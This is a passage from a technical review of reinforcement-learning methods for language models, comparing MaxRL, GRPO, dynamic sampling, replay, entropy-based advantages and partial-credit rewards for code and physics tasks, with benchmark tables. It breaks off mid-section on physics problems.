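The next experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters, trained to find paths through a million different 17 × 17 mazes. Mean subtraction (RLOO) with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL did with four. In the GSM8K experiment, a 360-million-parameter language model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, trained on the same word problems up to 50 times. The table also includes PKPO, which maximises pass@16 directly.

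| Method | Mazes, pass@1 | Mazes, pass@256 | GSM8K, pass@1 | GSM8K, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | – | – | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| GRPO | 39.6% | 43.0% | 29.3% | 48.8% |
| PKPO | 74.5% | 77.9% | 30.7% | 75.9% |
| MaxRL | 84.4% | 94.3% | 33.2% | 83.4% |

On GSM8K, MaxRL's gain in pass@1 is modest, but its gain in pass@1024 is very large. RLOO and GRPO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

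The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps, with 16 responses per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 on four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva). It also improved pass@k over both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, the 4B model solved 27 after MaxRL, compared with 23 both after GRPO and before training.

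The paper's headline gain over GRPO, "up to 20×", comes from these runs. It is a reduction in the number of samples needed from the trained model, not a gain in training speed or accuracy. On the four main benchmarks, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to have the same chance of at least one correct answer. The highest ratio, 20.5, came from another set of four benchmarks.

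The saving assumes a perfect verifier that picks out the correct answer from all the samples. That is realistic for formal proofs and for code with thorough tests, but not for most everyday questions. Without a verifier, one can take the most common answer instead, but the benefit is much smaller. The 4-billion-parameter MaxRL model scored 74.0% on MATH-500 this way, against 72.4% for GRPO. On AIME 2025 the scores were 26.7% and 23.3%, a difference of one question. The ratio also grows large when GRPO's pass@k curve is nearly flat, because GRPO then needs many more samples for a small rise in coverage.

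Zheng (2026) points out in *RL2ML* that comparing methods at the same learning rate can mislead. A formula with larger weights produces larger updates, and a model may improve faster for that reason alone. The MaxRL researchers tried several learning rates on ImageNet but used a single rate for all methods in the maze and language-model experiments, and MaxRL produced larger gradients than GRPO. Optimisers such as Adam cancel a constant difference in scale, so gradient size is unlikely to explain the whole result, but tuning each method separately would have been a cleaner test.

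Zheng also generalises the choice of objective with the weight p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning, γ = 1 gives maximum likelihood, and larger values give hard questions even more weight. Raising γ also makes the update noisier, because it then depends heavily on a few lucky responses. If one response out of 32 is correct, its score enters the update with a factor of 1/32 at γ = 0, 1 at γ = 1 and 16.5 at γ = 2. Zheng concludes that the best γ depends on the evaluation measure, the questions and the noise, so maximum likelihood is not always best. The argument is theoretical, and Zheng trained no models to test it.

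### Bias or benefit?

If the goal is average accuracy, the extra weight is arguably a bias, because the gradient of average accuracy gives every question a weight of 1 and any other weighting follows a different gradient. Zheng's analysis supports this for a single step, where a weight of 1 gives the largest immediate gain in pass@1 if questions do not interfere with one another and all updates have the same length.

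But the best next step does not always lead to the best final model. In the GSM8K experiment, RLOO optimized pass@1 directly and ended with the lowest pass@1 in the table. PKPO optimized pass@16 and reached 53.6% on that measure, while MaxRL reached 60.3%. A likely reason is that hard questions stop contributing to training if they get too little weight for too long. RLOO and GRPO moved the success rate on most training questions towards either 0 or 1, and the policy can learn nothing more from a question at 0. With MaxRL, the policy kept producing at least one correct response to more of the questions. MaxRL's slow start fits this explanation, since training on hard questions takes time to improve results.

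Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. They argue that if a model is flexible enough to solve every question, all the objectives have the same optimum, and the choice of objective affects only the path towards it. They compare the debate to the one over loss functions in classification, where the best choice varies from task to task. Their argument is correct about the optimum, but real training runs stop long before the model solves every question. The later MaxRL experiments suggest that the path can matter a great deal, especially for pass@k.

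The same experiments also tested Verma's view that evenly split questions deserve the most attention. One variant multiplied the mean-subtracted advantage by the group's estimate of p(1 − p), which favours questions of medium difficulty. On the 4-billion-parameter model, again with a perfect verifier, MaxRL needed 12.6 to 29 times fewer samples than this variant to reach the same coverage. Another variant maximised √p, whose weight rises on hard questions about as steeply as GRPO's but does not rise again on easy ones. MaxRL matched or beat this variant too, needing up to 12.4 times fewer samples. MaxRL's stronger emphasis on hard questions therefore seems to matter, as well as its lower weight on easy ones.

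GRPO's extra weight on nearly solved questions is harder to defend. It arises because the standard deviation is the same at a 95% success rate as at 5%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* conjectures that this weight contributes to the decline in pass@k when a dataset has many easy questions. A trainer can remove it by multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong responses in the group. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that the weight then becomes √((1 − p)/p), which is 4.4 at p = 0.05 and 0.23 at p = 0.95. They interpret the change as regularisation, since it reduces the pressure to eliminate every wrong response and leaves the policy some room to explore.

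Extra weight on hard questions is also useful only if rare successes can be trusted. When the policy is marked correct once in twenty attempts, the reference answer may be wrong, or the policy may have guessed. A weight of 20 amplifies such a success as much as a genuine solution.

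## Groups in which every answer gets the same mark

When all G responses to a question receive the same mark, no choice of weight makes them change the policy, so the compute used to generate them is wasted.

If a question has success probability p and the responses are independent, all G are correct with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The two events exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

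P(unanimous) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same mark is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and 66% at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

### How common unanimous groups are

Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on Big-Math.

| Responses per question | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
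| Share of groups that are unanimous | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing smaller groups directly from the 64 recorded responses gave nearly the same shares (43% for groups of eight). For 11.2% of the questions, the model's 64 responses were all right or all wrong, and the calculation counts these questions as unanimous at any group size. Bay and Yearick call this share irreducible, which is a little too strong. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question will still fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so more sampling would produce a success on some of these questions.

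Unanimous groups can be even more common in training. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight and found no variation in the rewards at 59% of the steps. The share rose from 54% early on to 62% late in the run. In *No Prompt Left Behind*, Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that unanimous groups made up between about 30% and 99% of a batch in two runs, and that generating responses took about half of the training time.

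If the trainer uses a KL penalty, a group whose answers all get the same mark still affects the policy, but only through that penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 MATH questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts.

### How large a group must be

In a very large group, GRPO multiplies the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses by √(p(1 − p)). Small groups fall short of this on average. Their success rate μ fluctuates around p, and because the curve √(μ(1 − μ)) bends downwards, fluctuations lower its average. From the curvature at p and the variance of μ, which is p(1 − p)/G, Bay and Yearick estimate the fraction of the limit that a group reaches as

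1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p))

A group therefore needs about 1/(8εp(1 − p)) responses to come within a fraction ε of the limit. The exact number is somewhat larger because the estimate does not fully account for unanimous groups.

| Success probability | 90% of the limit | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

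With a group of eight responses, the average multiplier reaches 93% of its limit at p = 0.5 but only 54% at p = 0.05. Even at p = 0.05, a larger group isn't always worthwhile. Going from 8 to 69 responses means generating 8.6 times as many, but makes the average multiplier only 1.8 times as large. The larger group also makes the update less noisy, but the extra 61 responses would have been enough to give seven other questions groups of eight.

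### When the policy almost never succeeds

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a 1-billion-parameter base model answered school word problems from GSM8K. When the prompt described the answer format but gave no examples, 63% of the responses had the right format but only 0.08% were correct. Some responses repeated the question or put fragments of web-page code between the answer tags.

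At a success rate of 0.08%, all eight responses in a group are wrong with probability 0.9992^8, or 99.4%. A run of 200 steps with 32 groups each would produce 6,400 groups, of which only about 40 would contain a correct response. Larger groups are a poor solution, since a question would need 866 responses for an even chance of at least one correct answer.

Three solved examples in the prompt raised the success rate to 18.3% before any training. At that rate, the formula predicts that 80% of groups are mixed. But in the first step of Hou's two runs, only 23 and 14 of the 32 groups were mixed. Chance affects batches this small, but the prediction was also too high because it applied the average success rate to every question. If the model never solved half the questions and solved the rest 36.6% of the time, the average would still be 18.3%, but in 51% of the groups every answer would get the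 same mark.

With the three examples, GRPO brought accuracy to 47% in one run and 50% in the other. Hou also trained with only the question as the prompt. The model then started at 0.23% accuracy, or an average of 0.6 correct responses out of 256 per step. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% and the other 1.3%. GRPO can therefore improve a model that starts this low, but how fast depends on a few lucky responses.

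### What a unanimous group can still contribute

Suppose the trainer gave every response in an all-correct group a fixed advantage of +c instead of zero, and every response in an all-wrong group −c. The average score of a correct response is ∇p/p. Scores average to zero over all responses, so the average score of a wrong one is −∇p/(1 − p). Multiplying by the advantages and by the chance of each kind of group gives an average contribution of

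c · [p^(G−1) + (1 − p)^(G−1)] · ∇p

So both kinds of group push towards a higher success probability on average, and the change in effect gives more weight to easy and hard questions.

The update is noisy when p is close to zero, because ∇p is also close to zero while the scores of the eight wrong responses are no smaller. Making those responses less likely moves probability to the policy's other possible responses, which are mostly wrong too. If the policy has no chance of solving the question, the average update is zero and each individual update is only noise.

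In an all-correct group, training at least reinforces responses that passed, but there may be little left to gain. At p = 0.95, training can add at most five percentage points. Reinforcing the sampled solutions can also speed up the drift Lochab and colleagues described towards a single approach.

### Drawing other questions instead

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, discard unanimous groups and sample until the batch is full. They call this dynamic sampling.

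1. The trainer draws a batch of questions and samples 16 responses to each.
2. It discards every unanimous group and puts the mixed ones in a buffer.
3. If the buffer holds fewer groups than a full batch, it draws more questions and repeats the first two steps.
4. Once the buffer is full, it computes GRPO advantages and updates the policy.

Dynamic sampling averages the update over a fixed number of groups with mixed marks, which keeps the update from shrinking and growing noisier as more questions get only correct answers. It adds little bias because the discarded groups would have contributed nothing, and every question still has the same chance of being drawn, so the questions' relative weights don't change.

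When the researchers added dynamic sampling as the last of several changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the changes. They also report that total training time hardly changed, because a few very long responses usually determine how long generation takes and the model needed fewer updates.

Later comparisons found that resampling required far more responses. In Bay and Yearick's 6,000-question simulation, it took 3.5 times as many. Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model that at first solved only about 2% of the problems in a batch, so filling one batch took around 50 times the usual number of responses. Over the whole run, dynamic sampling used 5.3 times as many responses as GRPO for the same number of updates and scored no better (49.6% against 49.9% on average over six mathematics benchmarks).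 With 1.5 times as many responses as GRPO, it completed 32 updates instead of 1,056 and scored 35.1%.

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gave DAPO and GRPO the same total number of responses. DAPO again did worse, by 2.4 points on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.8 on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Resampling seems worthwhile when spare generation capacity is readily available and mixed groups are not too rare. It is poorly suited to a cold start, and it does not help with the all-wrong questions, which go back into the dataset unsolved.

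### Reusing earlier responses

A trainer can also replace each unanimous group with a mixed group from a recent step, as Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) do in *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* with a method they call POPO. An older version of the policy generated those responses, so POPO multiplies each token's term in the objective by the token's probability under the latest policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping still limits how far the update moves from the latest policy. The only extra requirement is storage for one batch.

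The researchers tested POPO on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and on geometry problems with diagrams, using two 3-billion-parameter models.

| Method | Countdown accuracy | Responses | Hours | Geometry accuracy | Responses | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 205,000 | 2.8 | 44.9% | 492,000 | 6.8 |
| DAPO | 61.5% | 877,000 | 5.6 | 50.6% | 1,438,000 | 11.2 |
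| POPO | 60.4% | 205,000 | 3.2 | 50.0% | 492,000 | 6.8 |

POPO gets nearly all of DAPO's gain with about as much compute as GRPO. Deleting unanimous groups without replacing them barely improved on GRPO, so the benefit comes from keeping the batch full. However, POPO needs to replay recent groups. Training collapsed when the trainer drew at random from the last ten batches' worth of mixed groups, and also when it left out the correction for groups generated by an older policy. The buffer holds only groups that contained a success, so replay doesn't help with questions the model has never solved.

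*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replays single correct responses rather than whole groups. For half of each batch, the trainer picks a question the policy has solved before, takes one correct response from a buffer and samples seven new ones. The group is therefore mixed even if all seven new responses are wrong. In that case, the stored response gets an advantage of +0.875 and each new one gets −0.125, because ExGRPO, like Dr. GRPO, subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The method can't help with questions the policy has never solved. The trainer removes questions from the buffer once the policy solves them in every attempt.

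ExGRPO beat ordinary training by an average of 3.5 points on mathematics across five models. It also kept Llama-3.1-8B learning on a dataset where ordinary training collapsed. But it did worse than ordinary training when replay made up 75% of the batch instead of half.

Replaying single responses adds more bias than replaying whole groups. Mao and colleagues object that the stored response is in the group because it was correct, so the group mean no longer estimates the success rate of any actual policy. Replay also reinforces responses that were correct by luck. Zhan and colleagues saw models write useless blocks of code in mathematics answers and traced this to lucky responses in the buffer. They therefore replay the stored response that the current policy is most certain about, since such responses more often had valid reasoning.

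### Estimating the success rate from past steps

Kim and colleagues keep no old responses, only two running counts for each question, a for successes and b for failures. Both start at 1. When the question comes up again with k correct responses out of G, the trainer discounts the old counts by a factor λ and adds the new marks:

a ← λa + k,  b ← λb + G − k

The estimated success rate is p̂ = a/(a + b), and the advantage is

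Aᵢ = (rᵢ − p̂)/√(p̂(1 − p̂))

Suppose λ = 0.5 and the policy solves a question in two of eight responses, so a = 2.5 and b = 6.5. If the next eight responses are all wrong, a becomes 1.25, b becomes 11.25 and p̂ is 0.10, so each response gets an advantage of −0.33. If all eight are correct instead, p̂ is 0.74 and each advantage is +0.59. For a question the policy never solves, the advantage is −0.24 in the first group, −0.14 in the second and −0.09 in the third, which limits the noise from such questions.

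The method needs no extra responses and almost no memory. Its estimate p̂ is biased because it lags behind a changing policy. In the example, 36% of the estimate comes from the old counts. The lag does not change the direction of the average update, because a baseline from past steps does not depend on the response being scored. But it does distort the divisor, and therefore the weight of the question.

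Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.6% to 30.0% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.0% to 51.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The researchers chose λ for each model by its results on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates the reported gains. All four values they tried beat GRPO on the larger model, but λ = 1, which never discounts old marks, did slightly worse than GRPO on the smaller one. The counts help only if questions repeat. These runs went through the dataset four times, and on the first pass p̂ is computed from the starting values and the current group.

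### Advantages from token entropy

Le and colleagues leave mixed groups to GRPO and give the tokens of unanimous groups advantages based on entropy, which here measures how undecided the policy was when it chose the token. Their method is called RL-ZVP, after "zero-variance prompts", their term for questions with unanimous groups. If Hₜ is the entropy at token t, the advantage is

+αHₜ in an all-correct group,
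−α(H_max − Hₜ) in an all-wrong group,

where H_max is the highest entropy in the response and α is usually 0.1. In a correct response, the reward goes mainly to points where the policy could have taken another path. In a wrong one, those points get the mildest penalty, so that the policy can still explore from them. The calculation needs no extra responses.

Because the weights differ from token to token, the average update is no longer a multiple of ∇p. The formula assumes that undecided tokens matter most for reasoning, but the marks do not confirm this for any particular response.

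In Le and colleagues' own tests, RL-ZVP raised average accuracy from 31.1% to 33.9% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 49.9% to 55.1% on an 8-billion-parameter one. They then tested the smaller model with parts of the method removed.

| Variant | Average accuracy on three benchmarks |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.8% |
| RL-ZVP | 49.9% |
| Without all-wrong groups | 47.8% |
| Without all-correct groups | 47.3% |
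| Advantages of +1 and −1 instead of entropy | 46.9% |

All-correct groups contributed about as much as all-wrong ones, which suggests that they still provide a useful training signal. The last row is weaker evidence for using entropy than it appears. With α = 0.1, a token with an entropy of 1 in an all-correct group gets an advantage of only 0.1, so the switch to +1 also made its advantage ten times larger. The method is sensitive to the size of the advantage, since halving α to 0.05 removed the whole gain and raising it to 0.3 brought accuracy below GRPO's.

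*Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) reports much smaller gains from an outside test of RL-ZVP. Adding RL-ZVP to a version of GRPO that replays questions raised scores on text, image and video tasks by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, on models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The stronger baseline may have left less to gain, but the large improvements in the original experiments need more replication.

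### Questions the policy never solves

Some trainers try to get a first success by making the responses more varied. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) adjusts the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, based on each question's history. In *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), which trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, wider exploration cut the rate of unanimous groups by 17%. After further changes, about 5% of groups were still unanimous, and the trainers used RL-ZVP on those.

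If none of the policy's responses is correct, training needs information beyond pass-or-fail marks on those responses. Partial credit can separate nearly correct responses from those that are far off, and a judge can rank responses with the same mark. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) adds a teacher model's correct solutions to the training when every response to a question is wrong, which is equivalent to giving every token of the teacher's solution an advantage of +1. This requires a teacher that can already solve the question.

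## Partial credit for answers that are nearly right

In programming tasks, the verifier runs many tests, then reduces the results to one pass-or-fail mark. A graded reward keeps more of those results, so it can distinguish a program that failed one test in a hundred from one that crashed. Training can then update the policy even when every response in a group fails, without extra responses or a trained judge.

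### Scores a checker can compute

For code, the simplest graded reward is the share of tests passed, so a program that passes 45 of 50 tests gets 0.9. *RefineRL* (2026) uses a stricter version, which counts only the tests passed before the first failure and squares their share. Squaring reduces the credit for early, easy tests. A program that first fails on the sixth of ten tests gets 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would get without squaring, and one that first fails on the tenth gets 0.81.

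For text with a fixed target, a checker can give a reward that rises as the edit distance to the target falls. The edit distance, also called the Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. For example, "choclate" is one insertion away from "chocolate".

For numerical work, the reward can depend on the size of the error. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as heat or water flow vary in space and time. Two such programs may both run and return sensible-looking numbers, yet differ in accuracy by a factor of a thousand. The verifier first checks that the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format. If it doesn't, the reward is zero. If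 it does, the verifier measures the relative error L against a reference solution and computes

R = exp(−L/T)

With T = 0.05, the value in their runs, an answer that is off by 1% earns a reward of 0.82, one off by 5% earns 0.37, and one off by 20% earns 0.02.

### Partial credit as a check of random strictness

A reward that falls smoothly with error may look quite unlike a pass-or-fail mark, but Cai and colleagues show that it is the average of many such marks. A binary check with tolerance ε passes a response if its error L is at most ε. Suppose the verifier draws a new tolerance at random each time. The average mark for a response with error L is then the chance that the tolerance is large enough:

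E[mark] = P(ε ≥ L)

If the tolerance follows an exponential distribution with mean T, this probability is exp(−L/T), which is the reward above. An error of 5% earns 0.37 because 37% of tolerances in that distribution are 5% or more.

The shape of the reward curve depends on how the tolerance is distributed. If the tolerance is spread evenly between 0 and 10%, the reward falls in a straight line from 1 at no error to 0 at an error of 10%. Similarly, the share of tests passed is the chance of passing one test drawn at random from the suite.

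Training on the graded reward therefore has the same average update as training on the random binary marks, with less noise, if the only normalisation is mean subtraction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation breaks this equivalence, because random marks vary more than their averages. The derivation also shows that training on the graded reward maximises the chance of passing a check that may be much laxer than the one that matters. Cai and colleagues count a program as successful in evaluation if its error is at most 1%, but 82% of the tolerances implied by T = 0.05 are looser than that.

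Any reward that falls continuously from 1 towards 0 as the error grows matches some distribution of tolerances, so the equivalence does not help a trainer decide whether to use the exponential form or what value to give T.

The researchers tested the accuracy reward on a 7-billion-parameter model. They first trained the model on example programs, then on eight families of equations using GRPO with a group size of eight. The comparison run rewarded every program that executed and returned valid output.

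| Measure | Reward for running | Reward for running and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1, equations seen in training | 58% | 71% |
| Pass@8, equations seen in training | 76% | 84% |
| Pass@1, new equations | 3% | 10% |
| Pass@8, new equations | 21% | 33% |

These are large gains, but the binary reward in the comparison did not measure accuracy. A program with an error of 50% got the same reward as a nearly perfect one. The experiment shows that a trainer should measure accuracy if accuracy is the goal. It does not test whether exp(−L/T) would beat a binary reward given only when the error is below 1%.

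### What GRPO does to small differences

GRPO's advantage does not change if every reward in a group is multiplied by a positive constant a and shifted by a constant b. The new mean is aμ + b and the new standard deviation is aσ, so

(ar + b − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

This is harmless for binary rewards, because marks of 1 and −1 give the same advantages as marks of 1 and 0. For graded rewards, it means the absolute size of partial credit has no effect on its own. The table shows the advantages in four groups of eight.

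| Rewards in the group | Best response | Middle responses | Worst responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0s | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| One 0.01, seven 0s | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| One 1, one 0.9, six 0s | +1.85 | +1.61 | −0.58 |
| One 1, six 0.9s, one 0 | +0.66 | +0.33 | −2.63 |

In the second group, a response that earned one hundredth of the full reward gets almost the same advantage as a complete solution in the first. The slight difference comes from the tiny constant that implementations add to σ. GRPO therefore reinforces the best wrong answer in a group of failures almost as strongly as a correct answer.

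Squaring the rewards, as *RefineRL* does, would not help in that group, because a single nonzero reward has the same effect at any size.

The last group has a different problem. Partial credit lowers the advantage of its one correct response from +2.65 under binary marks to +0.66, and raises the advantage of each of the six near misses from −0.38 to +0.33. Most of the difference in rewards is now between the one complete failure and the other seven responses, so the update mainly teaches the policy to avoid that failure.

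The spacing of scores within a group matters as well as their order, so Yang (2026) goes too far in *Physics-R1* by concluding from this invariance that partial credit matters only when it changes the order of responses within a group. If the middle response in the third group had scored 0.1 instead of 0.9, the order would be the same, but its advantage would be −0.11 instead of +1.61.

Methods that only subtract the mean, such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO, preserve the scale of the rewards. Under Dr. GRPO, the response with a reward of 0.01 in the second group would get an advantage of about +0.009, compared with +0.875 for a full success in the first.

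### The share of tests passed

Reinforcing the best wrong answer is useful if that answer is a step towards a correct one. In programming, the share of tests passed is an unreliable measure of whether it is. A program that always prints "No" may pass half the tests of a yes-or-no problem, while a program with the right algorithm and one small bug may fail nearly all of them.

Mistral, a French AI developer, tried using the share of tests passed as the reward while training its Magistral reasoning models. According to its report, *Magistral* (2025), competitive programming problems are so strict that under binary rewards, many groups of answers all received the same reward and had to be discarded. In a 250-step trial with a 24-billion-parameter model, the proportional reward cut the discarded data to a third. But accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent competition problems, ended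 2% lower, and responses grew less in length during training. Mistral kept the binary reward because it suspected that partial credit gives a false signal to incorrect solutions and is sensitive to minor differences between programs.

This result is probably not due to GRPO magnifying small differences, because Mistral divided advantages by the standard deviation of the whole minibatch rather than of each group.

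Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a more thorough comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on 3,521 programming problems for 768 steps, with 16 responses to each problem, and changed only the reward. They used each batch for a single update, so clipping had no effect. The table shows the average results on 403 test problems.

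| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, share of tests | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Partial credit made no clear difference to pass@1 in three of the four comparisons and lowered it in the other. Pass@16 fell by about two points in all four. Two points is only eight problems, but the drops are less likely to be due to chance because they were all in the same direction.

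Partial credit sped up early learning with GRPO on the DeepSeek model, but the benefit faded later in training. The early gain was smaller with RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies partial credit when full successes are rare, which is consistent with the invariance described above.

In the GRPO runs with the DeepSeek model, partial credit did not have the hoped-for effect of helping the policy solve problems it otherwise could not. The two trained models either both solved or both failed 97% of the training problems, counting a problem as solved if any sampled program passed all the tests. On the remaining 97 problems, one model solved 52 and the other 45.

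The reward did distinguish between responses. Among groups whose rewards varied at all, 77.5% had at least three different values, and 47.2% of the responses in those groups scored strictly between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues instead attribute the problem to the direction of the updates. Brute-force shortcuts can score higher than nearly correct programs. Partly correct programs in the same group can also push the policy in different directions, so their contributions largely cancel.

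Two refinements did no better on the DeepSeek model. Giving harder tests more weight, an idea Li and colleagues took from Xiaomi's MiMo model, led to a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Rewarding the share of tests passed for the first 256 steps and using binary marks afterwards led to 40.6% and 57.8%, about the same as binary marks throughout. If partial credit had given binary training a better starting point, this schedule should have scored higher than binary marks alone.

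### VeRPO and the weight of easy tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, argue that partial credit for code can work if it does not give too much credit for easy tests. They measured how often programs written by Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, passed each test in TACO, a large set of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the programs passed each one.

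Give test j a weight wⱼ, and let ρⱼ be the share of the group's programs that pass it. A program's reward is the sum of the weights of the tests it passes. The group's mean reward is Σ wⱼρⱼ, so with mean subtraction the advantage is

A = Σ wⱼ (pⱼ − ρⱼ)

where pⱼ is 1 if the program passes test j and 0 if it fails. When most tests are easy, they make up most of the mean. A program then rises above the mean chiefly by passing more easy tests than the others, and progress on a few hard tests counts for little. Wang and colleagues call this cardinality bias.

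The problem comes from large sets of easy tests that a program tends to pass or fail together, because the reward then counts one ability dozens of times. The size of the mean reward is not the cause, since the trainer subtracts the same mean from every program's reward. A test that all programs pass therefore adds nothing to any advantage.

Their method, VeRPO, reduces the weight of a test if the suite contains many tests with similar pass rates:

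wⱼ = exp(−αρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ), with Nⱼ = Σᵢ exp(−(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)² / 2h²)

The numerator gives more weight to tests that few programs pass, and α = 2 sets how much more. Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a pass rate close to ρⱼ. The width h determines what counts as close, and δ is a small constant that keeps the division stable.

One of the paper's examples has 100 easy tests with a pass rate of 95% and 10 hard ones with a pass rate of 20%. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and five hard ones.

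| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

Weighting by difficulty makes a hard test worth 4.5 times as much as an easy one, but A still scores higher because there are ten times as many easy tests. VeRPO also divides the weight of each easy test by 100 and of each hard test by 10, which puts B ahead. Depending on the problem, B may not be closer to a full solution, since it fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes. VeRPO also uses a test's pass rate as a stand-in for what the test measures, but two tests with equal pass rates may measure different things.

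VeRPO then adds the advantage from partial credit to an ordinary advantage from binary marks. This addition matters because of how partial credit affects the value of success. If the policy succeeds with probability p and its failures earn m on average, the average reward from partial credit alone is

p + (1 − p)m

Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and its failures earn an average score of m = 0.8. Raising the success probability by ten percentage points adds only 0.02 to the average reward, because the failures already earned most of the credit. The policy gains just as much if the average score of its failures rises from 0.8 to 0.825, with no more successes. If complete solutions earn an extra binary reward of 1, the same ten-point rise adds 0.12, six times as much, while the gain from better failures stays at 0.02.

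#### Results on programming benchmarks

In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at a problem and saw the test results after each one. Every attempt earned partial credit. The binary reward applied to the whole sequence of attempts and shrank by 5% per attempt, so solutions that took fewer attempts earned more. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with ten such sequences per problem.

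With binary rewards, 60% to 70% of groups were typically unanimous. VeRPO kept that share below 25% for most of the run. The table shows pass@1 after training with different rewards.

| Reward | HumanEval-Plus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary (GRPO) | 91.2% | 60.9% | 43.3% | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of tests alone | 91.7% | 59.5% | 43.5% | 29.6% | 29.4% |
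| Difficulty weights alone | 91.5% | 59.8% | 41.6% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| VeRPO's weights alone | 92.3% | 62.1% | 45.2% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Share of tests plus binary | 92.1% | 61.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% | 35.8% |
| VeRPO | 93.1% | 62.5% | 45.7% | 33.1% | 40.4% |

Used alone, a reward based on the share of tests passed did worse than a binary reward on three benchmarks and very slightly better on the other two. The two rewards combined beat the binary reward alone on all five. VeRPO did best on every benchmark, and its gain was by far the largest on the hard Codeforces problems.

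Partial credit accounts for only part of that 8.8-point gain. Without the partial-credit term, VeRPO scored 34.7% on Codeforces, three points above GRPO. Partial credit with VeRPO's weights therefore added 5.8 points, while the unweighted share of tests added only about one. Restoring the division by the standard deviation lowered VeRPO's score to 38.1%, so preserving the scale of the rewards also seems to help.

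These results conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they first appear to. Both groups found that the share of tests passed is a poor replacement for binary marks, and that giving hard tests more weight doesn't reliably fix the problem. Li and colleagues did not try correcting for the number of similar tests, and they switched from partial credit to binary marks instead of adding the two. They also allowed only one attempt at each problem. With one attempt, VeRPO's average gain over binary GRPO on six benchmarks was 1.3 points, compared with 3.1 points with several attempts.

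The advantage with several attempts makes sense because partial credit can then show which attempt made progress. A second model, Qwen3-4B, scored an average of 3.5 points higher than with GRPO, which suggests that the gain isn't limited to the 8-billion-parameter model. The weights add only a tenth of a second to each training step.

### Partial credit for the form of an answer

Yang's experiment with physics problems produced results unfavorable to the graded reward. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on 2,268 problems, with 16 responses to each. The algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages as GRPO does but clips whole responses instead of single tokens.

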